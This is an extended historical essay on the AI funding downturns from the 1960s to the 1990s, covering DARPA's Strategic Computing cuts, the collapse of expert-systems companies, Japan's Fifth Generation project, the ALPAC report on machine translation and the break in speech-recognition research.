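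The programme did not return to its original goal. In 1989 Stephen Squires, who had run its computer architecture work, drafted a plan for a second phase that placed machine intelligence under software instead of giving it its own level. DARPA never released the plan, and the money and attention went to a new programme of high-performance numerical computing.

### The expert systems bust

The commercial boom began with R1, a program for configuring computer orders that John McDermott delivered to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. DEC called it XCON. Its first release had 480 rules. According to Haigh, most textbooks and magazine articles on expert systems described how XCON had eliminated a long process of review and testing and shortened deliveries by months. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

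Other companies wanted the same. Peter Hart, an AI researcher who co-founded one of the start-ups, recalled that a new expert systems company seemed to form every week. Some sold ready-made systems, some sold tools for building them, and others sold their staff's time.

Such a system was expensive to build because people had to write its rules by hand. An engineer interviewed a specialist, drafted some rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it and asked the specialist how to correct it. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, or about two rules per person per month. Maintenance was expensive too, since the rules had to change whenever the products or procedures they described changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

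DEC could afford this. At a rough guess of $100,000 a year for each of the 59 people, maintenance cost about $6 million, well below the claimed savings. But a company that needed only a third as many people and saved a twentieth as much would have broken even at best. As a computer manufacturer, DEC also had better access to the necessary skills than a bank or an oil company did.

Haigh thinks most buyers gave up because they couldn't build those skills. They had bought systems meant to replace scarce and expensive experts, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. AI specialists were in short supply, so their wages rose. John McDermott had predicted in 1984 that disappointed customers would carry on as long as some of their programs proved useful. This was true of DEC, but too few other companies had a program useful enough to justify the cost of maintaining it.

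The obvious solution was a general tool, an expert system without its rules, which customers could fill with their own knowledge. DARPA wanted one as well, because it would have served all three military applications. In 1984 it gave contracts to two young California companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found:

- **Teknowledge** got $1.8 million over two years, with the possibility of renewal. It already sold a small tool for personal computers, at $12,000 a copy.
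- **IntelliCorp** got $1.3 million, and a second contract later brought it another $2.8 million over five years. It had started out selling software to geneticists, and it was running out of money when its first general tool came on the market in late 1983.

Each company agreed to combine many features that researchers had built only separately, such as reasoning under uncertainty and explaining how the system had reached its conclusions. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's tool came late and lacked much of what the company had promised. At IntelliCorp, Fikes left in October 1987, and the remaining researchers worked on separate parts without making them fit together. Schwartz told both companies that DARPA would not pay for development beyond their current contracts. They survived mainly by writing custom software for individual clients, which is much less profitable than selling copies of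 a product. Teknowledge merged with another company in 1989, and the merged company's shares were delisted in 1993 for lack of trading.

The hardware business failed for a different reason. Most AI programs were written in LISP, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. Only LISP programmers had much reason to buy one. General-purpose workstations had a far larger market, which could fund much faster improvement, and once they ran LISP well enough, the special machines were hard to justify. Roland and Shiman write that newer, more powerful workstations displaced the LISP machines, and that the market for LISP machines collapsed.

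Customers were also moving away from LISP. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, insisted that the company write its expert systems in C, which was much more widely used. Teknowledge couldn't use money from its second DARPA contract to translate its tool from LISP into C, so it had to pay for the translation itself. The makers of LISP machines could therefore have lost most of their customers even if expert systems had done everything their sellers claimed.

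Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea whose practicality people disputed, and university-connected start-ups turned them into products at about the same time. They became standard, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. A general slump in software therefore can't explain what happened to expert systems. A database product also works for almost any company that keeps records, whereas each expert system needed a new set of rules.

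The commercial bust and the DARPA cuts were connected, but neither fully explains the other. Roland and Shiman trace Schwartz's hostility when he came to DARPA partly to the computer industry, where investors were tired of waiting for start-ups like Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to deliver products. Schank had predicted in 1984 that disappointed company presidents would complain to the top of the Pentagon, but the main critic turned out to be Schwartz, a computer scientist inside DARPA who had scientific objections of his own.

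### The four tests in the DARPA case

The first test is about missed targets. DARPA had certainly accepted some targets, since it published them itself. But the most ambitious ones weren't due until the early 1990s, so Schwartz could not have been reacting to their failure. The fate of the three applications doesn't follow their results closely either:

- DARPA dropped the vehicle soon after its successful obstacle tests.
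- One of the two teams working on the pilot's associate gave a spectacular demonstration in March 1988. Shortly afterwards DARPA ordered the Air Force to turn the project into a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. A government commission had urged the agency to do more prototyping, and DARPA was under pressure to show results. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure.
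- The Navy's battle management project did best. By 1987 one of its systems could do in ninety minutes planning work that normally took the Pacific Fleet's staff fifteen hours, and the Navy used it routinely.

In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), former DARPA insiders Brachman, Gunning and Burke say that the vehicle and the pilot's associate "did not succeed". This is a fair judgment of how the two projects ended, but DARPA made its decisions before it could have known how they would end.

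On the second test, Schwartz's cuts fell mostly on the work about which the most had been promised. Expert systems were central to the plan's claims about AI, and the vehicle was the plan's showpiece. Speech recognition, which had a precise target and was progressing toward it, got more money. The 1986 cuts don't follow this pattern, since the claims made for AI were bolder than those for computer architecture, yet AI lost much less money.

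The third test examines how the funder described failure in its own documents. Schwartz published his objections at about the time he took the job, so he didn't invent them afterwards to justify his cuts. But he objected mainly to AI's lack of general principles and made little of missed deadlines. DARPA said very little in public. It published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and Fields didn't mention the programme by name at the 1990 budget hearings. Officials justifying a cut normally point to the failure of the research, but DARPA's leaders had a reason to keep quiet, because the agency itself had made the promises to Congress.

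The fourth test separates the two cuts most clearly. In 1986 other computing research suffered more than AI did, which suggests that the deficit and managers' other priorities caused the first cut. But Strategic Computing's total budget rose from $102.3 million in 1987 to $132 million in 1988, just as Schwartz was turning against AI, so he could have spared AI in his first year without finding new money. A general shortage can't explain the second cut, although it may have made that cut harder to reverse, since the programme's budget was below $100 million again by 1990.

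The first cut fits the view that funders had their own reasons, and broken promises add almost nothing to the explanation. The second is better evidence for the broken-promises explanation than anything in the 1970s, because AI's results had fallen short of what the 1983 plan led people to expect, and Schwartz, who made the cuts, said so. But that cut also depended on who was in charge. Schwartz's predecessor, Saul Amarel, was an AI researcher who knew about many of the same weaknesses, including the poor prospects for a general expert system, and had responded by redirecting the work and increasing its budget.

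## The end of Japan's Fifth Generation project

Supporters of Strategic Computing and Britain's Alvey Programme won some of their funding by arguing that the Fifth Generation project might give Japan the lead in a new kind of computer, and that other countries had to respond. The project's budget grew for most of its life, it ended later than planned, and the Japanese government followed it with another national computing programme. Even so, the New York Times was dismissing the project as a failure by the time of its final conference in June 1992, and people often count it among the failures of the second AI winter.

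### What Japan planned and what others expected

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979, and its committees met well over a hundred times before agreeing on a design. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, explains that Japanese computing had caught up with the best foreign work, and that MITI now wanted a project that would take risks and contribute something original to world science. His summary is reprinted in the US Navy's *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (Rehn and Barron, 1993).

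In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) and staffed it with young researchers on loan, mostly from computer manufacturers. They had ten years to build a prototype that would:

- use logic programming as the link between its hardware and its software
- have about 1,000 processors working in parallel
- make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

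The public had heard about grander aims. MITI had presented its ideas at an international conference in October 1981. In a text published in 1982, Moto-oka of Tokyo University, the chairman of the project's main committee, wrote that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being" (quoted in Gaines, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*).

ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in 1992 that the planners had already given up much of this before the project started. They dropped machine translation and most of the work on pattern recognition, partly because companies and an earlier national project were already working on them. They also recognized that nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years. Fuchi denied that the 1981 conference had been deceptive. He said that most people then thought AI would never be of practical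 use, and that it was worth countering that view with a hopeful vision. But newspapers around the world had reported the vision as the plan.

In the United States the best-known account was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. According to John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the book's two main claims were that knowledge engineering (building programs like expert systems) would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organized a systematic effort to compete. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well but wasn't a disinterested observer, since he had helped found two companies that sold knowledge engineering.

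McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would become more important. He thought parallel machines for logic programming were straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work, but that common sense needed scientific discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He noted that the institute had only about forty researchers and was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. Yet Western computer scientists were using it to spur on their governments, with "apocalyptic language" about a battle that only one country's computer industry could survive.

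According to Gaines, the press added to the confusion. MITI was also funding a separate project to build very fast machines for scientific calculation, and much of the press treated the two as one. Readers could easily conclude that a single Japanese programme was about to beat American supercomputers and solve AI.

David Kahaner, who reported on the final conference in *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (Yamamoto and Barron, 1992), thought that the "impossibly high expectations" came from the West and that people should judge the project by its own claims. This is fair to the engineers, whose written target was more modest, but too generous to the project's leadership, since Moto-oka himself had made the comparison with human intelligence.

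### The bet on logic programming

A logic programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and that Ken is Mari's parent. It also contains the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If someone asks who Mari's grandparents are, the computer looks for a Y that satisfies both conditions, finds Ken and answers "Aiko". One application of a rule is roughly one logical inference.

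The planners believed that logic programming would let people write down knowledge as logical statements and let the computer divide the work of drawing conclusions among many processors. ICOT therefore designed machines that ran a logic programming language directly, and wrote an operating system in the same language.

Prolog, the language ICOT started with, didn't suit the second purpose. It tries rules in a fixed order and backs up when one fails, which is natural for a single processor. Furukawa recalls that Prolog had no basic way to express several things happening at once. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT solved this with a language called GHC, which simplified earlier ideas, including Concurrent Prolog by the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro.

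In GHC, every rule begins with a test called a guard. When several rules might apply, the computer checks their guards, commits to one rule that passes and discards the others. Different processors can then work on different parts of a problem without storing choices they may have to undo. But unlike Prolog, GHC didn't automatically go back to look for other answers, so programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves. Automatic search had been one of the attractions of logic programming. ICOT built its working language, KL1, on GHC.

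The hardware was a worse problem. ICOT and its partners made about 500 of their first special-purpose workstations, so they had to spread the cost of each new design over very few machines. LISP machines lost to general-purpose computers for the same reason.

ICOT's own figures suggest how hard it was to keep up. The speed of a single processor in its sequential machines quadrupled every three years. At that rate, the processors in the parallel machines it showed in 1992 would have been about six times as fast as those in the one it demonstrated in 1988, but they were only about two and a half times as fast. The parallel machines got much of their speed from having more processors, but ordinary processors could also work in parallel.

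ICOT accepted this in its plans for 1993 and 1994, which centred on moving KL1 and its operating system to ordinary Unix computers. High-performance workstations had been one of the five technologies the planners discussed before 1982.

### Results and verdicts

ICOT's parallel machine reached a speed near the bottom of the target range and had about half as many processors as planned. ICOT built five models of it. *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, from the IPSJ Computer Museum, highlights two, one with 512 processors and one with 256. The measured speed was 150 million inferences per second. The first sequential machine, running by December 1983, ran at about 30,000 inferences per second.

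*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the project's total cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. At the final conference, ICOT demonstrated more than twenty programs that helped design circuits, analysed proteins or reasoned about legal cases. MITI announced that anyone could get the source code of more than seventy large programs for free and use it without restriction. But the main programs still ran properly only on ICOT's special machines, which hardly anyone outside Japan had.

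On 5 June 1992, the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. According to the newspaper, the path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction, so Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a weakness.

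In the text of his speech that Kahaner printed, Fuchi called the old charge of recklessness a false impression and described the new critics as "claiming that the project has failed". A photo caption, however, quoted him as saying that critics had appeared "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals." Unless he departed from his text, the caption presented his critics' opinion as his own.

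The newspaper's claim about industry was better supported. Kahaner and other visitors repeatedly asked Japanese industrial officials how much the project had affected their companies, and the polite answer was "not much".

ICOT had also invited foreign scientists to evaluate the project, and they were much kinder. Fuchi himself chaired their closed workshop on the evening of 3 June, according to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*. Shapiro (1992), who took part, likened it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI to keep ICOT open. Shapiro did the same, and proposed that ICOT offer about fifty research grants of ¥10 million a year each.

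These evaluators wanted funding for their own subject to continue, so their praise doesn't count for much and their criticisms are more useful. Most speakers thought the software would matter more in the long run than the hardware, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro wrote that the applications had shown the approach was practical but not that it was better than others. He blamed the short time available and the fact that ICOT's researchers, rather than people who needed the applications, had built them.

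Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, admired the project's use of logic to design both machines and software. He wrote that the project would have to be called "a total failure" if judged by its economic impact so far, which was probably close to zero. He thought this was the wrong standard for basic research, whose benefits might take many more years to appear.

One evaluator's paper, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the way MITI organized the work. It argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware targets. Kahn had objected to dated milestones at DARPA for similar reasons. ICOT had some freedom, because it wrote the detailed plan for each stage only at the end of the previous one. But the commitment to special machines, which it had made at the start, was much harder to revise than the details.

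*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), published ten years after Feigenbaum's book, is the best source on why the manufacturers lost interest. It credits ICOT with reaching its planned speed and building an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But nobody put the applications into regular use. The manufacturers became disenchanted because they had no stream of applications that their customers found effective, and because everything depended on a language outside the mainstream. This assessment is close to the newspaper's, although Feigenbaum had predicted substantial success.

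The economics paper *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri et al., 1997) found that the project helped knowledge spread between organizations. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, so ICOT, a temporary institute with borrowed staff, was an effective way to bring them together. Almost 200 researchers worked there and then returned to their companies. But Odagiri and colleagues doubted whether the project was a model for later ones.

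The Fifth Generation project aimed to advance international science, as the free software shows, but it also aimed to help Japanese industry. Creative Computing (1984) printed a passage in which the Japanese said the project would foster creative technology for their own computer industry and "provide our country with bargaining power." Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) therefore overstate their case in *Japan's technology policy* when they reject the commercial standard altogether and say that industrial competitiveness was never the goal.

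Colin Garvey, who wrote about the project in *Pacific Historical Review* in 2019, observes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that AI insiders have written most of the field's history, usually from a narrowly American perspective. This is a reason to be careful with all such verdicts, because Americans naturally asked whether Japan had overtaken them, and a project can fail that test but still do a good deal for the country that paid for it.

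### Whether it collapsed

The budget is the best evidence on this. Furukawa gives totals for each stage, from which the yearly averages follow:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | about ¥8 billion | ¥2.7 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | about ¥22 billion | ¥5.5 billion |
| Final, as first planned | 1989–91 | about ¥21 billion | ¥7 billion |
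| Extra year | 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | ¥3.6 billion |

Average spending more than doubled between the first stage and the last. MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, and ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says it was to depend on results, so the government had regular opportunities to cut it. But the budget fell only after the ten planned years, in an extra year MITI had added for evaluation and improvements.

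A smaller follow-on project then ran for two years, and ICOT closed in 1995. According to the FGCS Digital Archive, a department at another institute continued related activities until fiscal 1998. Shapiro and his colleagues had wanted more than this, but the two extensions suggest that the sponsor had not given up on the project.

MITI was also well into its next programme, Real World Computing. *The Merits and Faults of Fifth Generation Computer Research* (Hwang, 1992), a South Korean assessment, reports that the new programme's founding committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992, two weeks before the final Fifth Generation conference. The programme was even more ambitious than its predecessor, with plans that included a parallel system of about a million processors and a neural network of a million artificial neurons.

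James Hendler toured Japanese laboratories in late 1992, and his report appears in the same bulletin as Furukawa's summary. He found that Real World Computing aimed to combine neural networks with symbolic AI and to support speech and translation research. Japan's Ministry of Education was also paying about $5.5 million for universities to develop a parallel computer, with AI among its uses. But both projects were basing their programming languages on C or close relatives of it. Logic programming had lost its privileged position, though none of this suggests that public funding for AI or parallel computing ended in Japan.

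The project did not collapse, although the hope that logic programming would become the basis of mainstream computing arguably did. In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Fifth Generation project failed and the Japanese government immediately withdrew from computing. The project did partly fail, but the government did not withdraw. This suggests that disappointment alone is not enough to cause a funding collapse.

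MITI's patience had limits, and it may have let the project reach a dignified end to avoid embarrassment. One of the 1992 evaluations, *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, expresses hope that foreign criticism won't discourage Japan from risky projects and raises the question of whether Real World Computing was already a step away from risk. But taking fewer risks in the next programme is very different from ending funding.

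### The programmes that answered Japan

In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, Garvey (2020) says that Japan's 1981 announcement of the project set off a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. The United States planned to spend more on Strategic Computing in five years than Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in eleven.

Japan's success in cars and semiconductors made the threat believable. Gaines wrote in 1984 that this credibility was "legitimating much related research in the West." Researchers who had struggled to convince their own governments could now point out that Japan had chosen the same subjects. Gaines also asked whether the Fifth Generation was being oversold, as AI had been in the 1960s, and whether another backlash would follow.

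A laboratory that seeks funding by warning that Japan will build an intelligent computer can lose its argument if Japan doesn't build one, even if the laboratory's own work goes well. The laboratory hasn't missed a target of its own, whereas a funder can blame a laboratory that promises a self-driving vehicle and fails to deliver it.

Four programmes drew on the Japanese threat, and each also had other reasons to exist.

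The *New York Times* said that the Pentagon had started Strategic Computing partly to meet the Japanese challenge, but Cooper had relied mainly on its military applications to win over Congress. Schwartz began to cut the program's AI work in late 1987, when spending on the Japanese project was still rising.

The British government planned the Alvey programme to last five years, so it ended in the late 1980s, before Japan had shown its final results. By then it had a purpose that didn't depend on Japan, which was to get companies and universities to work together. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, says European industry and universities had previously had very little contact, and considers the change in how governments organized such research to be the Japanese project's main effect abroad. Britain didn't replace Alvey with a national programme of the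 same size, but the timing makes it hard to blame this on ICOT's disappointing results.

ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme, began in 1984 and brought together companies and laboratories from different member countries. It was meant to help them compete with both American and Japanese firms, and cooperation across borders was also a political aim of the Community. These reasons remained after the Fifth Generation no longer seemed a threat. ESPRIT continued in successive phases until 1998, three years after ICOT closed.

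American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, to share the cost of research. The *New York Times* described it as a direct response to the Japanese project. Its members paid for most of the work, so it had to be useful to them whether or not Japan succeeded. They kept it going until 2000, long after the original threat had gone. Lenat's Cyc project, which began at MCC, became a separate company in the 1990s.

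None of the four ended promptly when the Japanese threat faded. However, Hwang dates ICOT's visible difficulties to the late 1980s, around the time Alvey was ending and Strategic Computing was losing its AI money. Officials who no longer feared Japan may have felt less pressure to renew Alvey or protect Strategic Computing. But Schwartz's own views and the federal deficit better explain DARPA's cuts, and Alvey had reached its planned end. The loss of the Japanese argument probably made both programmes harder to defend without being the reason anyone attacked them.

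If more people had checked the forecast, they could have seen sooner that it was wrong. ICOT published a journal in English, welcomed foreign visitors and held open conferences. McCarthy learned on a single visit early in the project that nobody there was working on common sense. Sponsors who already wanted a larger computing programme and researchers who stood to benefit had little reason to look for such evidence.

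In the early 1980s, MITI's reputation for good judgment was a reason for governments to spend money. By 1992, the Fifth Generation project had become an argument against such spending. Americans were debating whether their government should help companies compete, and the *New York Times* called the project a reminder that even MITI could misjudge which technologies would matter.

Feigenbaum seems to have kept his standing with American funders after his forecast failed. DARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for a panel to study expert systems and related work in Japan, and he chaired it. The panel visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992, and its report came out in May 1993 "with little fanfare", according to the Stanford University News Service.

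## What the affected fields lost and what survived

Feigenbaum kept his standing with American funders after a failed forecast, but American government funding for machine translation largely disappeared after 1966 and took about twenty years to return. Speech recognition lost eight to ten years of DARPA support. AI as a whole lost much of its reputation after the late 1980s, though it is harder to say how much money it lost.

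### Machine translation after 1966

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade before asking for advice on it. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, who later attacked speech research as well. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its progress. Another member, Alan Perlis, was an AI researcher.

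The committee accepted that research could deserve support either as science or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. It decided that the agencies had paid for machine translation mainly for practical reasons, and judged it accordingly. The main findings in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) were:

1. There was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 on its books looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator.
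2. Nobody had produced useful translations of general scientific text by machine alone. After eight years of work, researchers at Georgetown University had to have people correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.
3. Uncorrected output was hard to read. In a test on physics texts, people reading it were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.
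4. Correcting the output removed most of the savings. The Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for outside contractors.

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." Its first finding, that the government already had enough cheap human translation, would have weakened the case for funding even if the machines had worked fairly well.

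Broken promises also mattered. The committee printed recent samples from four systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and noted that the older ones were more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, considers this comparison unfair because the 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. But he agrees that the quality was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. His main criticism is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored businesses and other languages.

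The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics (the use of computers to study language) as a science, including experiments in translation. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres, which was more than the government had been spending on translation. The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, or $2 million a year. Hutchins puts the amount that went to American machine translation research at $12 to $13 million, because the larger figure included computer equipment and other projects.

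Hutchins omits computational linguistics from his list of the committee's final recommendations, although it is the first of the two areas the committee named. Many readers may have missed it too. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the committee that reviewed the report, attached a letter describing Pierce's proposal because of a fear that the report alone might end support for computational linguistics as well. The fear was reasonable, since an official looking for savings could accept the criticism of machine translation and ignore the advice to spend more elsewhere.

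Hutchins's *ALPAC* says that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. His shorter history, *Machine Translation*, says that it ended most research funding for a decade. The two figures probably refer to different kinds of funding, because *ALPAC* also says that general neglect lasted ten years and the lack of government support lasted longer.

Even in the United States, the research didn't stop all at once. A project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas project resumed three years later with money from the German company Siemens. Other projects had closed before the committee reported, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. American funding for Georgetown's system, which the committee criticized most directly, had also ended by then, in 1963.

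The damage to machine translation's reputation therefore fell on everyone still working on it, including people who had been careful in their claims. Victor Yngve, who led the project at MIT, had told Pierce that machine translation was useless without human correction, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge they needed. He had promised very little, but other scientists now considered his field hopeless. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". As late as 1984, researchers held a conference panel on when to expect the next ALPAC report.

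Machine translation research kept progressing in Europe and Japan during these years, so the field survived even though the United States lost its position in it.

### The interruption in speech research

After DARPA ended its first speech programme in 1976, it gave the subject little support until the mid-1980s. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-year break that ended in about 1986. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) dates the return of large-scale funding to 1984, when speech became part of Strategic Computing.

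The careers of James and Janet Baker show what happened to one line of speech recognition research in the meantime. As students at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, they worked under the first DARPA programme. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge about the speaker, the topic and the rules of English. The Bakers instead relied on statistics, such as how likely a given sequence of two or three words is. Their program compared the sounds it received with a dictionary of sounds and chose the most probable sequence of words.

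In 1975 the Bakers took this approach to IBM, one of the few places still working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Their program could handle 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode a sentence. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon because they thought IBM was too slow to develop simpler products. Less than three years later, Exxon gave up on speech recognition.

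The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems in 1982. It survived on custom projects, government research contracts and programs that recognized words spoken one at a time. In 1986 it won the first of a series of DARPA contracts for work on continuous speech. In 1997 it began selling a dictation program for personal computers that recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research Council traces that program directly to the work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975.

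Companies therefore preserved the most important idea from the first programme, but they weren't a reliable substitute for DARPA. Exxon left the business when it chose to, and IBM decided which problems the Bakers could work on. Nobody can tell how much sooner dictation software would have arrived with steady public funding. Research money alone could not have removed the whole delay, because computers had to become much faster before a program that took an hour to process one sentence could be useful.

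When DARPA returned to speech, it avoided another dispute over the tests by using what researchers call the common task method:

1. DARPA and the researchers agree on a measurable goal and on how to test it.
2. Every team receives the same data.
3. A neutral body, usually the government's standards institute, tests all the systems on the same material.
4. The teams meet, explain what they changed and how much each change helped, and adopt the methods that worked best.
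5. They repeat the process, usually every year.

Testing systems on material their makers hadn't seen made it harder to win money with an impressive demonstration, because a system that worked only on carefully chosen sentences would do badly. It also gave officials a record of progress to show their superiors. Some groups took part without DARPA money because they wanted the data and the comparison with other teams. Charles Wayne, whom researchers often credit with establishing the method, was a programme manager at DARPA from 1988 to 1992 and again from 2001 to 2005, according to AI Magazine (2020).

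A drawback of the method is that once every team can see which approach scores best, few have a reason to keep working on one that is currently worse but might eventually do better. The National Research Council reports that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, and the Bakers' statistical approach had itself been unusual when they began. The Council also reports that critics saw the tests as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research.

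The revival also produced a lasting institution. Even large companies couldn't easily afford enough recorded speech and text for their research, so in 1992 DARPA gave the initial grant for the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which collects and shares them. DARPA required the consortium to support itself through membership and licence fees. By 2022 it had more than 900 data collections, according to Cieri and colleagues. Because its users fund it, the consortium can survive a change of management at DARPA much more easily than a research group with a single grant.

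### Names and reputations

Drew McDermott's forecast of an AI winter ended with researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and some of this did happen. In his 2023 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh explains how a shared name can both help and harm researchers by comparing AI to a brand, which brings together things that would otherwise seem separate. A small route-planning program can look like a step toward a thinking machine if its authors call it AI. But if people stop believing in thinking machines, the program may lose support too, even if it works exactly as promised.

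A new name offers some protection from this. In the 1980s people often promoted expert systems as a less controversial alternative to artificial intelligence. When the systems disappointed buyers, that name became a problem too, because it implied that the program was as good as an expert. The National Research Council notes that some users began to say "knowledge-based systems", which described the technology rather than the goal.

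It is less clear that neural network researchers were avoiding a damaged name when they called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Symbolic researchers had already excluded them from AI. Elaine Rich, for example, dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, at the height of the boom. Because the leading AI textbooks ignored their work, neural network researchers had good reason to use another name whether or not AI was fashionable. Scientists also choose names to distance themselves from each other. McCarthy later said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, so that he wouldn't have to accept or argue with its founder, Norbert Wiener.

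Haigh thinks that whether people called work AI depended more on the people, institutions and funders involved than on its technical content. If so, a fall in use of the name mainly shows that it had become less useful for getting money. That is a loss for anyone whose reputation or department depended on the name.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who had promised little lost funding because others had promised much. In machine translation they clearly did, but the American AI budget of 1988 points the other way. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the federal total hardly changed. If DARPA's disillusionment had immediately spread to other funders, their spending should have fallen too. This is only one year, though, and a laboratory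 that lost a DARPA contract didn't necessarily receive the new civilian money.

The change in mood hurt the best-known AI researchers but helped some others. *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, argues in its summary that AI became more pluralistic because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches "created space for new ideas." At DARPA, for example, Schwartz cut funding for expert systems but began to fund neural networks and machine learning.

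### Measures of the field's size

No single series of figures covers AI funding from the 1960s to the 1990s. People who want to know how severe the winters were therefore have to rely on short runs of budget data or on indirect measures:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it can show about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of SIGART, the main American AI society of the 1970s | 1,241 (1973) | 3,500 (mid-1978) | Very little, since joining was cheap |
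| AI in the recommended computer science curriculum | Advanced elective (1968) | One of ten subjects for all students (1991) | Some demand for teachers, but nothing about grants |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books | Peak in the late 1980s | Under a third of the peak (2010) | Nothing directly |
| US patents related to AI | About 100 (1985) | Over 900 (1996) | Some company interest in the technology |
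| Federal AI research funding, without Strategic Computing | $165 million (1987) | $159 million (1988) | A direct measure, but the series ends in 1988 |
| DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences | $35 million a year (1991) | $22 million a year (1996) | A direct measure, but it covers more than AI |

The SIGART figures reflect AI's growing popularity among computer scientists, not just the growth of their profession. SIGART was a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

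SIGART membership is a much less useful measure for the later winter. AI researchers founded their own national association in 1979, and it eventually replaced SIGART as the centre of the field, so a later fall in SIGART's membership could simply mean that people had joined the new association. The association's own numbers would need similar care, because its conference in the 1980s was partly a trade show. Attendance could fall a long way if companies stopped sending salespeople and recruiters, even if no researchers left the field.

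AI teaching grew through both supposed winters. In 1968, the ACM's model curriculum included one AI course, meant for master's students and undergraduates specializing in theory. It suggested that lecturers might simply survey examples of what AI had achieved, which implies there was not yet much theory to teach. By 1988, an ACM task force considered AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science. The 1991 curriculum required all students to study the area, but for only nine hours of lectures.

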